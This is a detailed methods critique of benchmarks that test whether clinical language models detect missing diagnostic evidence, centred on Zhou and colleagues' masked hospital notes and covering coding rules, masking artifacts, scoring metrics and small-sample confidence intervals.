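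The difference matters because US hospital coders must record some uncertain diagnoses as if they were established. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), issued by the federal health agencies CMS and NCHS, took effect on 1 October 2026 and requires this when a hospital inpatient's diagnosis at discharge is "probable", "suspected", "likely", "possible" or "still to be ruled out". If the doctor writes that the patient has either one disease or another, the coder records both as if confirmed.

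For outpatients the rule is the opposite. Coders leave out a "probable" disease and record the symptoms or abnormal results instead. HIV is an exception to the inpatient rule, since coders record only confirmed cases. But a doctor's statement that the patient is HIV-positive counts as confirmation, even without a documented test. In general, the code depends on what the doctor states, not on whether the patient meets clinical criteria.

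The inpatient rule is reasonable for billing. CMS and NCHS's rationale is that patients get similar tests and early treatment whether a disease is suspected or established. But the rule is a serious problem for labelling evidence. If the patient with chest pain goes home with a diagnosis of "probable myocardial infarction", she gets a heart attack code, just as she would if an angiogram had shown a clot. If her doctor writes "myocardial infarction or Takotsubo", she gets both codes. An outpatient with the same evidence might get only a code for chest pain.

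An inpatient code is therefore a fair label for the disease her doctors thought most likely, but it doesn't indicate whether they had enough evidence. The Boston coders used earlier editions of the guidelines, so researchers using their codes should check the wording that applied then.

A patient's record does not always support the diagnosis it is coded with. *Diagnostic accuracy, clinical characteristics, and prognostic differences of patients with acute myocarditis* reviewed 291 admissions coded as acute myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The disease was confirmed or still suspected in 106 (36%). In another 57 (about 20%), the record held insufficient evidence, and in 10 more nobody had excluded coronary artery disease as the cause. A dataset that treated all 291 codes as established diagnoses would have mislabelled most of them.

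The accuracy of diagnosis codes for heart attacks depends on the type. *Assessment and Treatment of Patients With Type 2 Myocardial Infarction* describes a review of 633 patients coded as having a type 2 heart attack, in which the heart muscle needs more oxygen than it receives, usually without a fresh clot. Only 57% met the definition, and 42% had injured heart muscle without a heart attack. The general ICD-10 code for acute heart attacks is more accurate. *Validity of Acute Cardiovascular Outcome Diagnoses Recorded in European Electronic Health Records* includes four European studies of that code. The diagnosis was confirmed in at least 85% of coded patients in three of them, but in only 42% in the fourth.

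Part of this variation comes from what researchers compare the codes with. *The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding*, a Danish study, compared them with the treating doctor's diagnosis and found better agreement than earlier Danish studies that had applied strict criteria. Those earlier studies counted a patient as free of the disease if the record lacked a required test, even when a doctor had diagnosed and treated it. This merged "ruled out" with "undetermined", so some of the codes they rejected may have been right. The strict comparison is still the relevant one for judging whether a record contains sufficient evidence.

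Zhou and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by checking the evidence in the notes against the criteria, but a wrong code could still have led them to check for the wrong disease.

### Removing the answer from the note

If a patient note includes the diagnosis, it tests only whether a model can copy. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the current diagnosis from the notes and, where applicable, details of medication and discharge.

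Removing the diagnosis can also remove the word "probable", which may be the doctor's only explicit statement that the evidence was insufficient. The note then looks like any other heart attack note. If the labellers judge its evidence too generously, they will label the note complete even though it was incomplete from the start.

Treatments are hard to remove fully because doctors mention them throughout a note. An insulin pump listed among a patient's belongings points to diabetes. If the note says that the patient "returned from the catheter lab with one stent", a reader can infer that an angiogram showed a narrowed artery, so deleting the angiogram report would not make the record incomplete. A model that made this inference would be reasoning well, but its answer would be marked wrong because the record was labelled incomplete.

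Removing too much from a note can take out evidence needed for the diagnosis. Discharge details may include a late test result that the criteria require, or a follow-up scan showing that the heart has recovered, which favours Takotsubo. Labellers should therefore apply the criteria to the final version of the note that the model will see.

Even a carefully edited note may reflect hindsight. A doctor who writes a summary at the end of a hospital stay knows the diagnosis and tends to select the findings that support it. If a doctor consults a model on the first day, the record is less orderly, with tests pending and several diseases still under consideration.

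### Marking the evidence

Reading about 25,000 long notes by hand would take years, so Zhou and colleagues had several language models mark most of the evidence. The models worked together as agents, each assigned one part of the job, and looked for descriptions in each note that matched the criteria. People marked a sample of the notes for comparison.

An earlier version of Zhou and colleagues' paper includes the finished labels for the acute liver failure case. The labels record that information about cirrhosis is missing and list the supporting evidence: a CT scan showing brain swelling, an INR of 1.6 (a sign that the blood clots slowly) and symptoms lasting less than seven weeks.

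The off-the-shelf model's answer in this case shows that a label applies to a note and a disease together. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and classified the information as sufficient. It cited a blood pH of 7.20 and a high lactate level, which support that diagnosis. "Sufficient" was therefore a defensible answer for acidosis, although it was wrong for acute liver failure.

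The agents may overlook a second mention of a finding, which then stays in the note after masking. They may mark a sentence that is irrelevant to the criteria, so that deleting it leaves a complete note labelled "incomplete". They may also accept a vague description as meeting a criterion when a clinician would not.

Such mistakes do the most harm when they follow a pattern, because the same process labelled the training and test notes. Suppose the agents mislabelled 5% of the 4,874 notes in the final test, or about 244. A clinician who judged every note correctly would score 95%, while a model that had learned to repeat the agents' mistakes could score 100%. Zhou and colleagues' confidence intervals would not reveal the problem, because they come from repeatedly resampling the test notes, and a wrong label stays wrong in every sample.

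The comparison with human annotators is the main safeguard, but its results are in a supplement, and the main text gives no figure. A bare percentage would be hard to interpret anyway. With half the notes complete and half incomplete, two people who labelled them by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

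If chance agreement is 50%, observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8, and 75% gives only 0.5. Sample size matters too, since 10 wrong labels in 200 notes would be compatible with a true error rate from about 3% to 9%. Reporting agreement on the marked findings separately from agreement on the final label would also help, because one overlooked sentence can reverse the label of a note that the agents otherwise marked correctly.

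Zhou and colleagues also prepared a small set without relying on the agents. Two experts marked the evidence in 20 published case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and the team added 15 from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. These labels are probably better, but with 20 reports a single answer changes a model's score by five percentage points. The reports are also public, so some models may have been trained on them, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases. Zhou and colleagues have released these reports and the collected criteria, but privacy rules prevent them from releasing the hospital notes, so outsiders can't easily check the labels that matter most.

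### Deleting enough evidence, but not too much

To make a complete note incomplete, a researcher must mask enough findings that the note no longer meets the diagnostic criteria. If a disease requires at least k findings from a list and the note contains p of them, the researcher must delete at least p − k + 1. For example, if a patient without symptoms has three abnormal blood sugar results and the criteria for diabetes require two, the researcher must delete two, because deleting one leaves the note complete. When any single finding is enough for the diagnosis, the researcher must delete all of them. Zhou and colleagues say they masked "portions of the evidence" but don't give the amount in the main text. The safest procedure is to apply the criteria again to the masked note and label it according to the result.

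The finding also has to be removed from every part of the note. A troponin result may appear in the history, the table of blood tests and the doctor's summary. Other findings can still be inferred after they are deleted. If someone deletes "no history of cirrhosis" but leaves "previously healthy", the note still implies that the patient had no cirrhosis.

Domain experts reviewed the masked notes to confirm that the diagnosis had not changed. This check is necessary because a note that now points to another disease would have the wrong reference answer. But it does not establish that the note is incomplete. If the summary still includes the troponin result, the diagnosis is unchanged and the note passes. The reviewers also needed to check whether the remaining evidence still met the diagnostic criteria.

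The three sets contain 12,841 masked notes, and reading each for two minutes would take about 430 hours. With that much work involved, it is also important to know how thorough the review was, but the main text does not give the number of notes the experts read or rejected.

If the reviewers dropped the notes in which masking changed the diagnosis, they also made the dataset easier. In the remaining notes, the evidence is incomplete but the most likely disease is still the right one. In a clinic, a missing finding can make the wrong disease look most likely, as when a patient with Takotsubo has not yet had an angiogram. A model most needs to report insufficient evidence in these cases.

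### Traces of the deletion

Deleting text can leave marks that have nothing to do with medicine, such as a heading with no text under it, a numbered list that jumps from 3 to 5, or a table of blood tests with one row missing. About 8,500 of the training notes are incomplete, so a model has many chances to learn to associate such marks with the answer "insufficient". It could then score well without applying the criteria.

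Testing on new diseases or at another hospital would not expose this shortcut if the notes there had been masked in the same way, because they would contain the same marks. ConfiDx's results don't settle whether its models used the shortcut. On the main test, the models flagged 59–66% of the incomplete notes, but their explanations of what was missing were right only 21–25% of the time. This gap would appear if the models were detecting deletions, but also if they were assessing the evidence and explaining what was missing was harder than flagging the note.

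Masked notes also differ from the incomplete notes that doctors write. A real record often shows why a finding is missing. For example, the patient may have been unconscious and unable to give a history, the scanner unavailable, or the result pending. Doctors may also skip a test because they expect a normal result or because the patient is too ill to leave the ward. In a masked note, the doctor had the finding and acted on it, so the rest of the text may still reflect it.

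Masking also covers only part of what Zhou and colleagues mean by insufficient evidence. Their definition includes ambiguous signs and inconclusive test results, but masking only removes information. A model could learn to detect a missing ECG and still treat one that the cardiologist described as "difficult to interpret" as sufficient evidence. Finally, using equal numbers of complete and incomplete notes makes training easier, but it may train a model to predict that half of all records are incomplete, which will be wrong in many clinics.

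### Controls that would separate reading from guessing

Most of these problems are testable. The table compares a model that checks the criteria with one that has only learned to detect deletions.

| Version of the note | Correct label | Model that checks the criteria | Model that detects deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, untouched | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Required finding deleted | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
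| Irrelevant sentence deleted | Complete | Complete | Incomplete |
| Incomplete as the doctor wrote it | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |

A test built only from untouched and masked notes, the first two rows, cannot distinguish the two models. Adding the other two rows would.

For the irrelevant deletion, a researcher removes text that does not affect the criteria from a complete note, using the same procedure as for the real masking. The deleted text has to be of the same kind as the text removed in the real masking. If that was a troponin result from a table, the control should remove another blood result, not a sentence about an old knee operation. Suppose a model flags 10% of the untouched notes, 40% of those with an irrelevant deletion and 65% of those with a required finding deleted. The deletion itself would account for 30 points of the 55-point increase, and the missing evidence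 for the other 25. Including notes with irrelevant deletions in the training set, labelled complete, would also make the shortcut less useful to learn.

A similar control restores the deleted finding in different words and in a different part of the note. The correct label becomes "complete" again, so a model that uses the meaning of the text should change its answer.

Naturally incomplete notes are harder to collect, but the coding rule for inpatients lets researchers look for stays coded for a disease that the doctor's discharge diagnosis calls "probable" or "suspected". Doctors may use these words even when the criteria are met, so clinicians would still have to check each note. If insufficient evidence were as common as in the myocarditis review, researchers would have to read about 1,000 records to find 200 incomplete notes. The true disease may also remain unknown, and then a note can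 test only whether a model recognises that evidence is missing. Notes written early in a hospital stay, before the decisive test, avoid this problem because the later record gives the diagnosis.

Clinicians should then apply the written criteria to a mixture of all four kinds of note, without knowing the labels or how many notes of each kind there are. For each note, they would answer "met", "ruled out" or "undetermined" and name any missing finding. They could also guess which notes had been edited. If they guessed right more often than chance, that would suggest the masking leaves visible traces. Subtler traces might remain even if they did no better than chance, because a model can pick up patterns that people overlook.

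Zhou and colleagues did something close to this when they compared ConfiDx with clinicians. They had two groups of specialists read 200 notes from MIMIC-U and judge which disease the patient had and whether the evidence was sufficient. One group, with experts from hepatology and emergency medicine, named the reference disease in 162 cases. In the other 38, the experts may have been wrong, the hospital's diagnosis may have been wrong, or the editing may have removed something the experts needed. A clinician with access to the original notes could find out which.

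## Scoring whether a model notices missing evidence

Once the notes are labeled complete or incomplete, the first step in scoring the "insufficient evidence" flag is to count how many notes of each kind the model flagged and how many it didn't. This gives four counts.

| | Model flags the note | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete note | Correct flag (TP) | Missed gap (FN) |
| Complete note | False alarm (FP) | Correctly unflagged (TN) |

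Four measures come from these counts:

- Recall on incomplete notes, R = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of incomplete notes that the model flags.
- The false-alarm rate, F = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of complete notes that it wrongly flags.
- Precision, P = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of its flags that are right.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R) combines precision and recall, and lies closer to the lower of the two.

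Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a model that flags every note has perfect recall. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation and flag any problems. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict that covered completeness, the model flagged 40–42% of the notes with a fact removed and 32% of the notes with nothing removed.

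Changing the instructions can raise a model's recall without making it better at distinguishing faulty notes from sound ones. In a separate test on texts that physicians had labelled for errors, Fox and colleagues added a request to check completeness. The share of faulty texts the model caught rose from 88% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 53% to 73%.

### Off-the-shelf models on the Boston notes

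Zhou and colleagues report F1 and a measure they call Accuracy^EU, where EU stands for evidence uncertainty. It is the share of incomplete notes that the model recognised as incomplete, which is recall on those notes. Ordinary accuracy also counts the complete notes, so a model that never flagged anything would score 0.5 on a set that is half complete.

Four off-the-shelf models were tested, each with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best at flagging incomplete notes was DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its F1 was 0.102 and its recall was 0.057, which means it flagged roughly 139 of the about 2,437 incomplete notes in the 4,874-note test set.

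Zhou and colleagues do not give precision or the false-alarm rate in their main text, but both follow from the published scores. Multiplying out the definition of F1 gives F1·P + F1·R = 2PR, and solving for P gives

P = F1·R / (2R − F1)

For DeepSeek-R1-70B, precision is 0.102 × 0.057 / (0.114 − 0.102), or about 0.48. The denominator is so small that, given rounding in the published scores, the value could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.55. Flagging notes at random would give a precision of 0.5, since half the notes are incomplete. So this model rarely flagged a note, and its flags were no better than chance.

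With equal numbers of complete and incomplete notes, the false-alarm rate is F = R(1 − P)/P, where R is recall and P is precision. Here F is about 0.06, and the model flagged complete and incomplete notes about equally often.

Wrong diagnoses were part of the problem, since the models named the right disease in only 20–22% of notes. But recall is calculated without checking the diagnosis, so a model gets credit for flagging an incomplete note even if it names the wrong disease. Reporting how often a model gets both the disease and the flag right would fix this.

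### The best trained model

After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1-70B was again the best of the four at flagging, with a recall of 0.658 and an F1 of 0.709. The same formulas give a precision of about 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.20. In the test set, that means roughly 1,600 correct flags, 830 missed gaps and 480 false alarms.

The table compares these results with two strategies that ignore the note entirely. All precision and false-alarm figures are derived.

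| | Recall | F1 | Precision | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best off-the-shelf model | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.48 | 0.06 | about 0 |
| Best trained model | 0.658 | 0.709 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Flag every note | 1 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag half the notes at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

F1 is a poor measure here because flagging every note scores 0.667, only slightly below the best trained model and above the weakest, which scored 0.644. *MedRECT* (2025), a test of error detection in Japanese and English clinical texts, reports this baseline beside its results. Calling every text faulty gives an F1 of 0.713 in Japanese and 0.693 in English. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall avoids the problem, because any strategy that ignores the note scores zero. Training made a large difference by that measure.

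These derivations assume that exactly half the test set is incomplete and that Zhou and colleagues computed recall and F1 on the same answers. The published intervals probably understate the sampling error. Zhou and colleagues give 0.652 to 0.665 for the trained model's recall, but with 2,437 notes the range should be roughly 0.64 to 0.68. The gap between the trained and off-the-shelf models is far too wide for this to affect the comparison.

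### When fewer records are incomplete

Just as the rheumatoid arthritis criteria mislead more often where the disease is rare, a flag is less likely to be right where incomplete records are rare. If a share s of records is incomplete, then

P = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

If records lack evidence at the 13.6% rate of missing information reported in the survey of US primary care clinics, 136 of every 1,000 would be incomplete and 864 complete. The best trained model would flag about 89 of the incomplete records and 171 of the complete ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. The other rows below use made-up shares for comparison.

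| Share of records incomplete | Correct flags per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Missed gaps per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 188 | 17 | 15% |
| 13.6% | 89 | 171 | 47 | 34% |
| 30% | 197 | 139 | 103 | 59% |
| 50% | 329 | 99 | 171 | 77% |

If 13.6% of records were incomplete, an unflagged record would still have about a 6% chance of being incomplete. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 10% for half the flags to be right at the same recall. Fox and colleagues think a working system could tolerate a rate of about 10% at most.

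A model with lower recall can therefore be more useful. One method that Fox and colleagues tested lists the facts established in the transcript, then checks whether the note includes each one. It caught only 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact, but its false-alarm rate was 2.7%. At those rates, with 13.6% of notes incomplete, nearly six in ten flags would be correct. Comparing a note with a transcript is a different task from comparing it with diagnostic criteria, so a diagnostic model might not achieve the same rates.

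The 13.6% is only a stand-in for the share of records that fail to meet the criteria. *Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (2005) reports what 253 clinicians said about 1,614 visits in 2003. eWeek reported that the survey asked only about important information that was known to exist, so it left out tests that nobody had ordered, which are a typical reason for insufficient evidence. It also counted missing letters and medication lists, many of which would have had no bearing on a diagnosis. The true share could be higher or lower, and it surely varies between clinics.

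The calculation also assumes that the model has the same recall and false-alarm rate in a clinic as on edited hospital notes. A clinic can check this by having clinicians label a random sample of its records, including records the model did not flag. Checking only flagged records would measure precision but not recall.

### Commercial models on published cases

Privacy rules generally prevent hospital notes from being sent to commercial models, so Zhou and colleagues used the 35 published case reports to compare these models with ConfiDx. They gave each model the true diagnosis and the diagnostic criteria, and asked whether the note contained enough evidence. A clinician reviewed every answer. The models did not have to find the disease first, so this tested their ability to check the evidence more directly than the test on the Boston notes did.

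On the 20 PubMed Central reports, the five large models averaged 0.52. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 0.65, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lowest at 0.45, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell in between. The off-the-shelf 70-billion-parameter models averaged 0.40, and the ConfiDx models scored 0.80 to 0.90.

DeepSeek-R1 did not notice the missing evidence in the primary biliary cholangitis case. In a case from the *New England Journal*, Claude accepted a diagnosis of cardiac arrest although the note did not meet the criteria for it and could also have described a faint.

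With so few reports, the choice of confidence interval matters. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For 18 right answers out of 20, this runs from 0.77 to 1.03, although a proportion can't exceed 1. For 20 out of 20, the interval has no width, which would mean the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that such intervals contain the true score less often than they should. Intervals made by resampling the questions, as Zhou and colleagues did on their larger sets, also did badly on small tests.

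Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This interval never goes below 0 or above 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds it much more accurate than the usual formula. Its coverage, the proportion of intervals that contain the true value, is mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%.

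| Model | Score | Right answers out of 20 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 9 | 0.26–0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 13 | 0.43–0.82 |
| Weakest ConfiDx model | 0.80 | 16 | 0.58–0.92 |
| Strongest ConfiDx model | 0.90 | 18 | 0.70–0.97 |

Because the models all read the same reports, comparing their answers report by report is fairer than checking whether the intervals overlap. Only the reports that exactly one of two models got right help to separate them. The case most favourable to ConfiDx is that its strongest model got every report right that DeepSeek-R1 did, plus five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so the comparison can't establish that ConfiDx is better. The strongest ConfiDx model leads both o1 and Gemini by nine reports, and the chance of a split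 at least that lopsided between equally good models is at most about 2%, whichever reports each model got right.

The scores are also hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues do not specify in their main text how many of the 20 notes were incomplete. If half were, random guessing would score about 0.50, and most of the large models scored close to that. If all were, the score is simply recall, and a model that flagged every note would get 1.00. ConfiDx was trained on data in which half the notes were incomplete and may simply have been more likely to flag notes. Separate recall and false-alarm rates would show whether it could tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

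ConfiDx also outperformed all five large models on the *New England Journal* reports, where a single answer changes the score by nearly seven points. The large models date from August 2024 to February 2025, so these results don't show how models from late 2026 would perform.

### Scoring the missing item

A model can correctly flag that evidence is missing but give the wrong reason. To score the reason, a grader compares the items the model lists as missing with a reference list. In the acute liver failure case, the trained model's answer matched the reference.

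When several items are missing, the grader needs two numbers. Item recall is the share of the missing items that the model named, and item precision is the share of the items it named that are missing. Suppose a disease requires five findings and the note lacks two. A model that names three findings as missing, but is right about only one, has an item recall of 1/2 and an item precision of 1/3. A model that lists all five every time has perfect item recall, but its item precision is 2/5, and its list doesn't help in choosing the next test.

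Zhou and colleagues calculate a single score by dividing the number of correct explanations by the "total number of explanations for incomplete evidence". If that total counts the reference explanations, the score is item recall, and a model can raise it by listing more explanations. If it counts the model's explanations, the score is item precision, and a model can score well by naming only the most obvious gap.

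The reference answer should come from the diagnostic criteria, not from the deleted text. The patient with a single HbA1c of 7.0% needs a second abnormal result, which could be another HbA1c or a high fasting glucose. If the deleted sentence contained the fasting glucose, a grader who accepted only that answer would wrongly reject a request for another HbA1c.

On Zhou and colleagues' measure, the off-the-shelf models averaged 0.017 and the trained models scored 0.214 to 0.245. The best trained model explained roughly 37% of the gaps in the notes it flagged, assuming that all its correct explanations came from those notes and that the notes it missed had about as many gaps each. Guessing could also do fairly well, since if one of three listed findings is missing, naming one at random is right a third of the time. A useful baseline would be a program that is given the disease and always names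 the finding most often deleted for it.

Physicians also graded the models' explanations for 100 incomplete notes on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant less than 20% was correct and 5 meant more than 80% was. Two physicians graded each note, and a third settled disagreements. Off-the-shelf LLaMA-3.1-70B and Med42-70B, a medical model, received the lowest grade on 69 and 75 notes, respectively. After training, they scored above 2 on about half of the notes (50 and 53).

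These grades are hard to reconcile with the automatic scores. No off-the-shelf model flagged more than about 6% of incomplete notes, yet 25 to 31 of these 100 explanations scored above the lowest grade. The physicians may have given credit for partly relevant reasoning, or the models may have named a gap when asked about it separately while still calling the evidence sufficient.

Physicians can't grade thousands of explanations, so researchers often have another model do it, though physicians should still grade a sample. Fox and colleagues' results suggest asking the grading model narrow questions, such as "Does this answer mention the missing angiogram?", rather than whether the explanation is complete. Models in their tests were much better at checking for a specific fact than at noticing that something was absent.

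Some gaps also matter more than others, but weighting them requires written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details without such rules, the models rarely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.18). Two graders with a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.66, although the models and the set of details also differed.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

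BERTScore is a common automatic measure of how closely a model's text resembles a reference. It uses a language model to turn each word or word fragment into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each piece of one text with the most similar piece of the other and averages the similarities. Similar words raise an answer's score even if the one word that differs reverses the answer's meaning. "The patient has no history of cirrhosis" and "the patient has a history of cirrhosis" share nearly all their words but have opposite implications for a diagnosis of acute liver failure.

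Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, had models write the conclusions of medical reviews from summaries of the underlying studies, then repeated the test with the studies' claims reversed. Gemini Flash 2.5's BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845. The average correctness grade from a panel of three models fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5. Five of the seven models had slightly higher BERTScores with the false evidence than with the true.

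BERTScore can also mark down correct answers. *StethoLM* (2026), which describes a model that interprets heart and lung sounds, warns that BERTScore may penalise "basilar crepitations" when the reference has "crackles at the lung bases", which means the same thing. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of measures for medical reports, found that BERTScore tolerates harmless rewording but penalises clinically important errors too little.

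Some evidence is more favorable to automatic measures. *RadEval* (2025) compared them with the number of errors radiologists found in reports. Across all reports, BERTScore had no significant relationship with the number of clinically significant errors. Among reports on the same study, however, higher scores went with fewer such errors, and BERTScore was among the best measures.

Zhou and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, to score explanations of the diagnosis but not explanations of what was missing. Training raised BERTScore by an average of 97%, while the share of correct explanations rose by only 25–44%. Some of the gain in similarity may have come from the format. The reference explanations are lists of short quotations from the note, and a model trained on thousands of them learns to write such lists whether or not it picks the right quotations.

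## Other tests that remove evidence, and what they found

Zhou and colleagues deleted findings from hospital notes. Other researchers have left items out of clinical scores, cut clues from exam questions, and removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and the images showing the tumour from brain scans. In all of these tests, models often gave definite answers when the researchers wanted them to abstain, but only some of the tests show that abstaining was right. The newest model tested is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so the error rates may not hold for the strongest models of December 2026.

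### Scoring rules with missing items

ClinDet-Bench (Watanabe and colleagues) has the most reliable labels, because arithmetic can show whether the missing items could change the answer. A physician with ten years of experience wrote its 94 short cases, which apply 16 scoring rules for conditions such as pneumonia and appendicitis. Most rules have six cases: two that are complete, two that lack items that could not change the answer (determinable), and two that lack items that could (undetermined).

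Each of the eight models answered cases only for the rules it had explained correctly, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick explained 11 rules correctly and answered 65 cases, while o3-pro answered all 94.

With a basic prompt that asked only for the judgment, the models scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on complete cases. On undetermined cases, scores ranged from 0.11 for GPT-5.2 (3 of 28 correct) to 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick (14 of 22). The Wilson intervals for these two scores are 0.04–0.27 and 0.43–0.80, so GPT-5.2 was clearly worse than Llama 4 Maverick with this prompt. Gemini 3 Pro (0.43) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.57) are too close to rank on 30 cases each.

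The models did much better on determinable cases, scoring between 0.80 and 1.00, though some abstained unnecessarily. One case describes a newborn's colour, heart rate, crying and breathing, but not its muscle tone. The Apgar score gives up to 2 points for each of these five features, and 7 or more is normal. The four recorded features already add up to 7, and muscle tone can only raise the total. GPT-5.2 counted the points correctly but answered "unable to determine" because one feature was missing.

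Asking the models to check their own work did not help. In a separate session, o3-pro reviewed the 32 answers it had given to undetermined cases under the basic prompt and judged all of them correct, although 21 were wrong.

The instructions do not explain how to treat an item that the case leaves out, so some answers may look worse than they are. When a case does not mention a stroke, readers commonly assume the patient has not had one, and a model that does the same may be marked wrong. It is not reasonable, however, to assume that an unreported blood test was normal. Scoring unmentioned conditions and unreported tests separately would show how much this reading habit affects the results.

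The cases are also much simpler to judge than a diagnosis from a hospital record. Each is a few sentences long, and the question names the rule to apply. A model that fails on them will probably struggle with diagnostic criteria too, but a model that passes might still overlook a gap in a 1,600-word note.

### Exam questions with a clue deleted

Exam questions come closer to diagnosis, but it is harder to tell when removing a fact has made one unanswerable. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a test called MedAbstain from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from US medical licensing exams and half from AMBOSS, a private question bank. They had GPT-4.1-mini list the key facts in each question, choose the one whose removal would make the known answer hardest to find, and rewrite the question without it. They also made versions of the questions with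 an option to abstain.

For a sample of 50 questions, human annotators then judged whether a clinician would abstain after the deletion, for example by asking for more information or ordering tests. They labelled 49 and thought abstaining was right in 38 (77.55%). In the other 11, they thought a clinician could still answer with confidence. The annotators also rated how important each deleted fact was. When they considered it at least helpful, they favoured abstaining more than 90% of the time.

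Those 11 questions show the danger of labelling a case "incomplete" just because someone deleted something from it. GPT-4.1-mini had the right answer and was used to find the most damaging deletion, yet about 22% of the questions remained answerable. The remaining facts may have been enough, or the answer options may have narrowed the choice. If Machcha and colleagues had labelled all 49 questions "incomplete" because of the deletions, a reader who correctly judged whether each one was answerable would have had a recall of only 78%. A model would also have received credit for abstaining on the 11 questions that a clinician could answer.

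If the same share of the masked notes in the Boston test set still met the diagnostic criteria, about 550 of the 2,437 notes labelled incomplete would be mislabelled, and a perfect model would appear to miss more than a fifth of the gaps. The true share could be quite different, because Zhou and colleagues deleted findings that matched written criteria, and because a sample of 49 questions is compatible with anything from 13% to 36%. Even so, deleting a finding chosen for its importance does not guarantee that the record becomes incomplete.

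The annotators' labels can also be used to check the models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models abstained on 7 of the 49 questions, and the annotators agreed with 5 of those decisions, a precision of 71.43%. The annotators favored abstaining on 38 questions, so recall was 13.16% (5 of 38). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model "rarely abstains unnecessarily".

Abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, so abstaining at random would have had a precision of about 78%. The models abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and on 18% (2 of 11) of those that did not, so these results don't suggest that they could tell the two kinds of question apart. But with only seven abstentions, they may have had some ability that this sample was too small to detect.

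The prompt may also have discouraged abstaining. It told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to guess.

On the full set of questions, Machcha and colleagues found that adding an option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty more than deleting the clue did. They measured uncertainty as the number of options a model's answer set needed to include the right answer 90% of the time. Part of the increase may be mechanical, because the extra option is one more candidate for the set. The weak effect of the deletion is more informative, since losing the most important clue should have made the models noticeably less sure. Using larger models, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often models abstained, and switching on Qwen's "thinking mode" made it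 abstain slightly less often.

### Removing the right answer instead of the evidence

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They left the questions themselves intact but replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

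| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.97 | 82.8% |

The published LLaMA-3 results contain an error somewhere, because the share of all answers that were wrong (79.8%) is lower than the share that were both wrong and confident.

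GPT-5 did best on the original questions, with 83% right, but it chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o did. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 on the altered ones, and it had by far the fewest confident errors. It looks worse than GPT-4o if judged only by how often it abstained, but a doctor who could see its stated confidence might have found its wrong answers less misleading.

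Removing an answer option takes nothing away from the patient's record, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues present this test as a model of clinical situations in which the evidence is insufficient. For example, the patient without symptoms has HbA1c results of 7.0% and 6.8%, which together establish diabetes. If a question about her offers only prediabetes, an overactive thyroid, Cushing's syndrome and "insufficient information", it leaves out the right answer even though the evidence for that answer is complete. The accurate response is "none of these", but the test counts "insufficient information", which is false, as the only correct choice.

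A question that asks for a fact, such as which nerve supplies a muscle, may not involve a patient whose evidence could be incomplete. A model could also work out the right answer, fail to find it in the list and choose the closest match. That would be a fault in software that makes doctors pick a diagnosis from a menu, but a different one from overlooking a missing test.

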